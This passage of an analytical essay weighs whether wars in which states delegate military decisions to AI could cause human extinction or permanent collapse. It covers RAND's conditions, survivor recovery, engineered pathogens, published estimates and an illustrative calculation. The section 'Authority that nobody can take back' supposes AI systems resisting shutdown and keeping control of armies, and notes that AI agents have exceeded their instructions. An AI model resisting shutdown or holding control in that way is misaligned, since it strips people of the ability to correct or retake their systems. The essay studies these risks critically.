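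Wars between states rarely meet the first condition. Nobody in the flash-war scenarios or the failed negotiations wants to kill everyone. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that an accidental war, however terrible, would leave survivors, but it is much weaker evidence about what their lives would be like.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND set the wrong test, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed around 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. If an AI gained control of humanity in a similar way, the group argues, it could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction.

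This criticism of the test is fair, because a permanent loss of control would itself be existential. It also weakens RAND's fourth condition, since an AI that ruled people could make them maintain it. But the Dutch example shows only how quickly people can submit. The Netherlands was free again five years later because other countries kept fighting. Anyone who makes this argument still has to explain how an AI would gain control everywhere and why nobody could ever take it back.

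### Whether survivors would rebuild

Even if no AI took control, survivors might never rebuild an advanced civilisation. They would have to work in a damaged environment, without the easily reached coal, oil and ores that earlier generations used up. But they would have books, improved crops and huge amounts of refined metal in the ruins, and they would know that antibiotics and electricity are possible. A billion survivors would be plenty to run an industrial economy if they could organise one. No global civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is little evidence about whether survivors could rebuild one.

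A later disaster might also wipe out the survivors. RAND warned that the risk of this could be high, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a planet too damaged by nuclear war to divert an asteroid. But natural disasters on that scale are extremely rare. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. If survivors stayed weak for 1,000 years, that would add up to about 0.1%. The estimate already covers ancestors who had no industry, and even if survivors were ten times as vulnerable, the risk would be only about 1%.

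The more serious danger would come from other people, because a war between great powers might have no clear end, and survivors could be left with the remaining weapons.

### Engineered pathogens in a war

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that leading states have run major biological weapons programmes, and that some may be doing so secretly now despite an international ban. Advances in biology could produce agents far worse than natural diseases. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. They warned that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to stop such bacteria.

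Still, killing everyone with a disease is very hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. RAND points out that a pathogen wouldn't need to be so lethal if somebody also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres, but that would take an attacker who wants extinction. A government normally wants its own people to live, so it has little reason to release a disease it can't control. A wartime release may be more likely to come from an accident, such as a missile hitting a laboratory, or from a desperate regime that trusts a vaccine too much.

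The claim that such pathogens are possible has reasonable scientific support, but there is much less support for the claim that a state would use them in a war. Delegating military decisions to AI would affect this risk mainly by making a great-power war more likely.

### Authority that nobody can take back

A war could leave most people alive but put them permanently under the control of machines, or of a few people whose machines nobody else could challenge. A government losing the war might hand AI systems control of its drones, arms factories and communications because people were too slow or too few to run them. After a ceasefire, it might fear taking back control while its rival's systems were still running. The longer this lasted, the fewer officers would know how to do the work themselves.

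Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, as Eisenhower's pre-delegation orders apparently did, but any later president could have cancelled the orders. The loss would be permanent only if the AI systems resisted being switched off or the people who benefited from them stayed in power indefinitely.

AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions on real computer systems, but none has come close to keeping control of an army. Armies also depend on fuel, spare parts and workers who can refuse to cooperate. The case that an AI could keep control of one therefore rests mostly on argument, with a few early warning signs. This route deserves attention because it is the only one in which delegation could directly cause permanent harm to humanity, without a nuclear winter. It also becomes more plausible as robots and automated factories need fewer people.

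### Threats that a machine carries out

Commitment races could lead to another kind of disaster, in which an AI system acts on a threat that its makers never expected it to carry out. A government that wants the strongest possible deterrent has a reason to threaten whatever its rival most fears losing. It might program a system to destroy cities and food supplies, or build warheads that make fallout last longer. RAND thought extinction implausible unless somebody was trying to bring it about, but a threat could give a machine an extremely destructive goal even though nobody wanted the machine to pursue it.

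There is very little evidence for this route. Weapons designed to produce long-lasting fallout would explode with less force and require a big change in strategy. In a discussion of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the writer guessed about a 3% chance of such a change in the next 70 years. A government would also aim its threat at a rival, not at humanity as a whole, and the physical limits RAND described would still apply. No state is known to have built a system to guarantee extinction, although Perimeter shows that a state will build one to guarantee retaliation.

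### Published estimates

Researchers have tried to quantify the risk from nuclear war. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Ord gave his estimates in 2020. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Source | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
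|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Extinction through nuclear war before 2100 | 1% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe through nuclear war in the next century | about 0.1% |
| Nuclear specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction through nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction through nuclear war by 2100 | 0.074% |

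In the tournament, the specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was about seven times the superforecasters'. The specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity at 8%, and the superforecasters put it at 4%. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate suggests that the specialists thought about 7% of such catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 2%. These percentages are rough because the estimates are medians, but they suggest that the two groups disagreed more about whether humanity would survive such a catastrophe than about whether one would happen.

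Estimates for all causes together are much higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 from the 2008 survey, and Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Ord attributed most of that risk to AI escaping human control. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues, 2024), between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. None of these figures is specific to wars in which states delegate decisions to AI. They are also judgements about events that have never happened, and ÓhÉigeartaigh describes researchers in this field as fumbling in the dark.

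### The four factors with numbers

A simple calculation shows where the disagreement comes from. All the inputs here are invented. Say there are 0.2 serious crises a year between nuclear powers, or one every five years. Each has a 1% chance of becoming a nuclear war, 20% of those wars grow large, and 1% of large wars prove unrecoverable:

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.000004

That is 4 in a million a year, or about 0.03% over 75 years. If delegating decisions to AI tripled the chance that a crisis became a war, the risk would rise to 12 in a million a year, or about 0.09% over 75 years. If automatic retaliation also tripled the chance that a war grew large, it would reach 36 in a million a year. If better warning systems instead halved the chance of war, the risk would fall to 2 in a million a year.

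Changing the final factor has a much bigger effect:

| Chance that a large war is unrecoverable | Yearly risk without delegation | Yearly risk if delegation triples the chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04 in a million | 0.12 in a million |
| 1% | 4 in a million | 12 in a million |
| 10% | 40 in a million | 120 in a million |

Someone who accepts the top row and thinks AI triples the chance of war still gets an existential risk more than 300 times smaller than someone who accepts the bottom row and thinks AI makes no difference. Two people could therefore agree completely about flash wars, automation bias and wargames, and still disagree about whether the danger is existential. Delegation may hardly affect the chance that a war ends or permanently cripples humanity, unless it changes how many weapons states fire or leaves AI in permanent control.

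The other inputs are uncertain too. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper on emergency foods, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. The invented figures imply only 0.04%. If the chance of war were 1% a year and the chance that humanity never recovered from it were still 1%, the risk before any effect from AI would be 100 in a million a year.

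The expected deaths are also a reason to care, whatever the size of the existential risk. With the invented figures, tripling the chance that a crisis becomes a war raises the chance of a large nuclear war over 75 years from about 3% to about 9%. If such a war killed 5 billion people, that increase would mean nearly 300 million more expected deaths, even if humanity was certain to recover.

### Evidence that would change minds

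A nuclear war would seem less survivable if several independent climate models predicted that 2,000 warheads used on realistic targets would send close to 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, or if hardy crops failed in the growth-chamber trials. A return to Cold War arsenals, which peaked at over 70,000 warheads, would undermine RAND's argument that there aren't enough weapons to reach everyone, as would proof that a state had built weapons meant to make large areas uninhabitable for decades.

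People who think such a war could be existential would have less reason to worry if large fire experiments showed that modern cities rarely produce firestorms, or if outside scientists reproduced the Los Alamos results with moist air and larger weapons. Successful field trials of resilient foods would also reduce the concern, especially if food-exporting countries signed and rehearsed agreements to keep trading in an emergency. More wargames between AI models wouldn't help resolve this part of the dispute, regardless of how often the models launched nuclear weapons.

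Judging the risk of permanent loss of control requires different evidence. A military could run an exercise in which commanders, without warning, had to take back every function they had given to AI while the simulated war continued. If their forces could still fight and supply themselves a week later, the delegation was probably reversible. If commanders refused to switch the systems off because they expected to lose without them, that would be a reason to worry even if the systems had followed every order.
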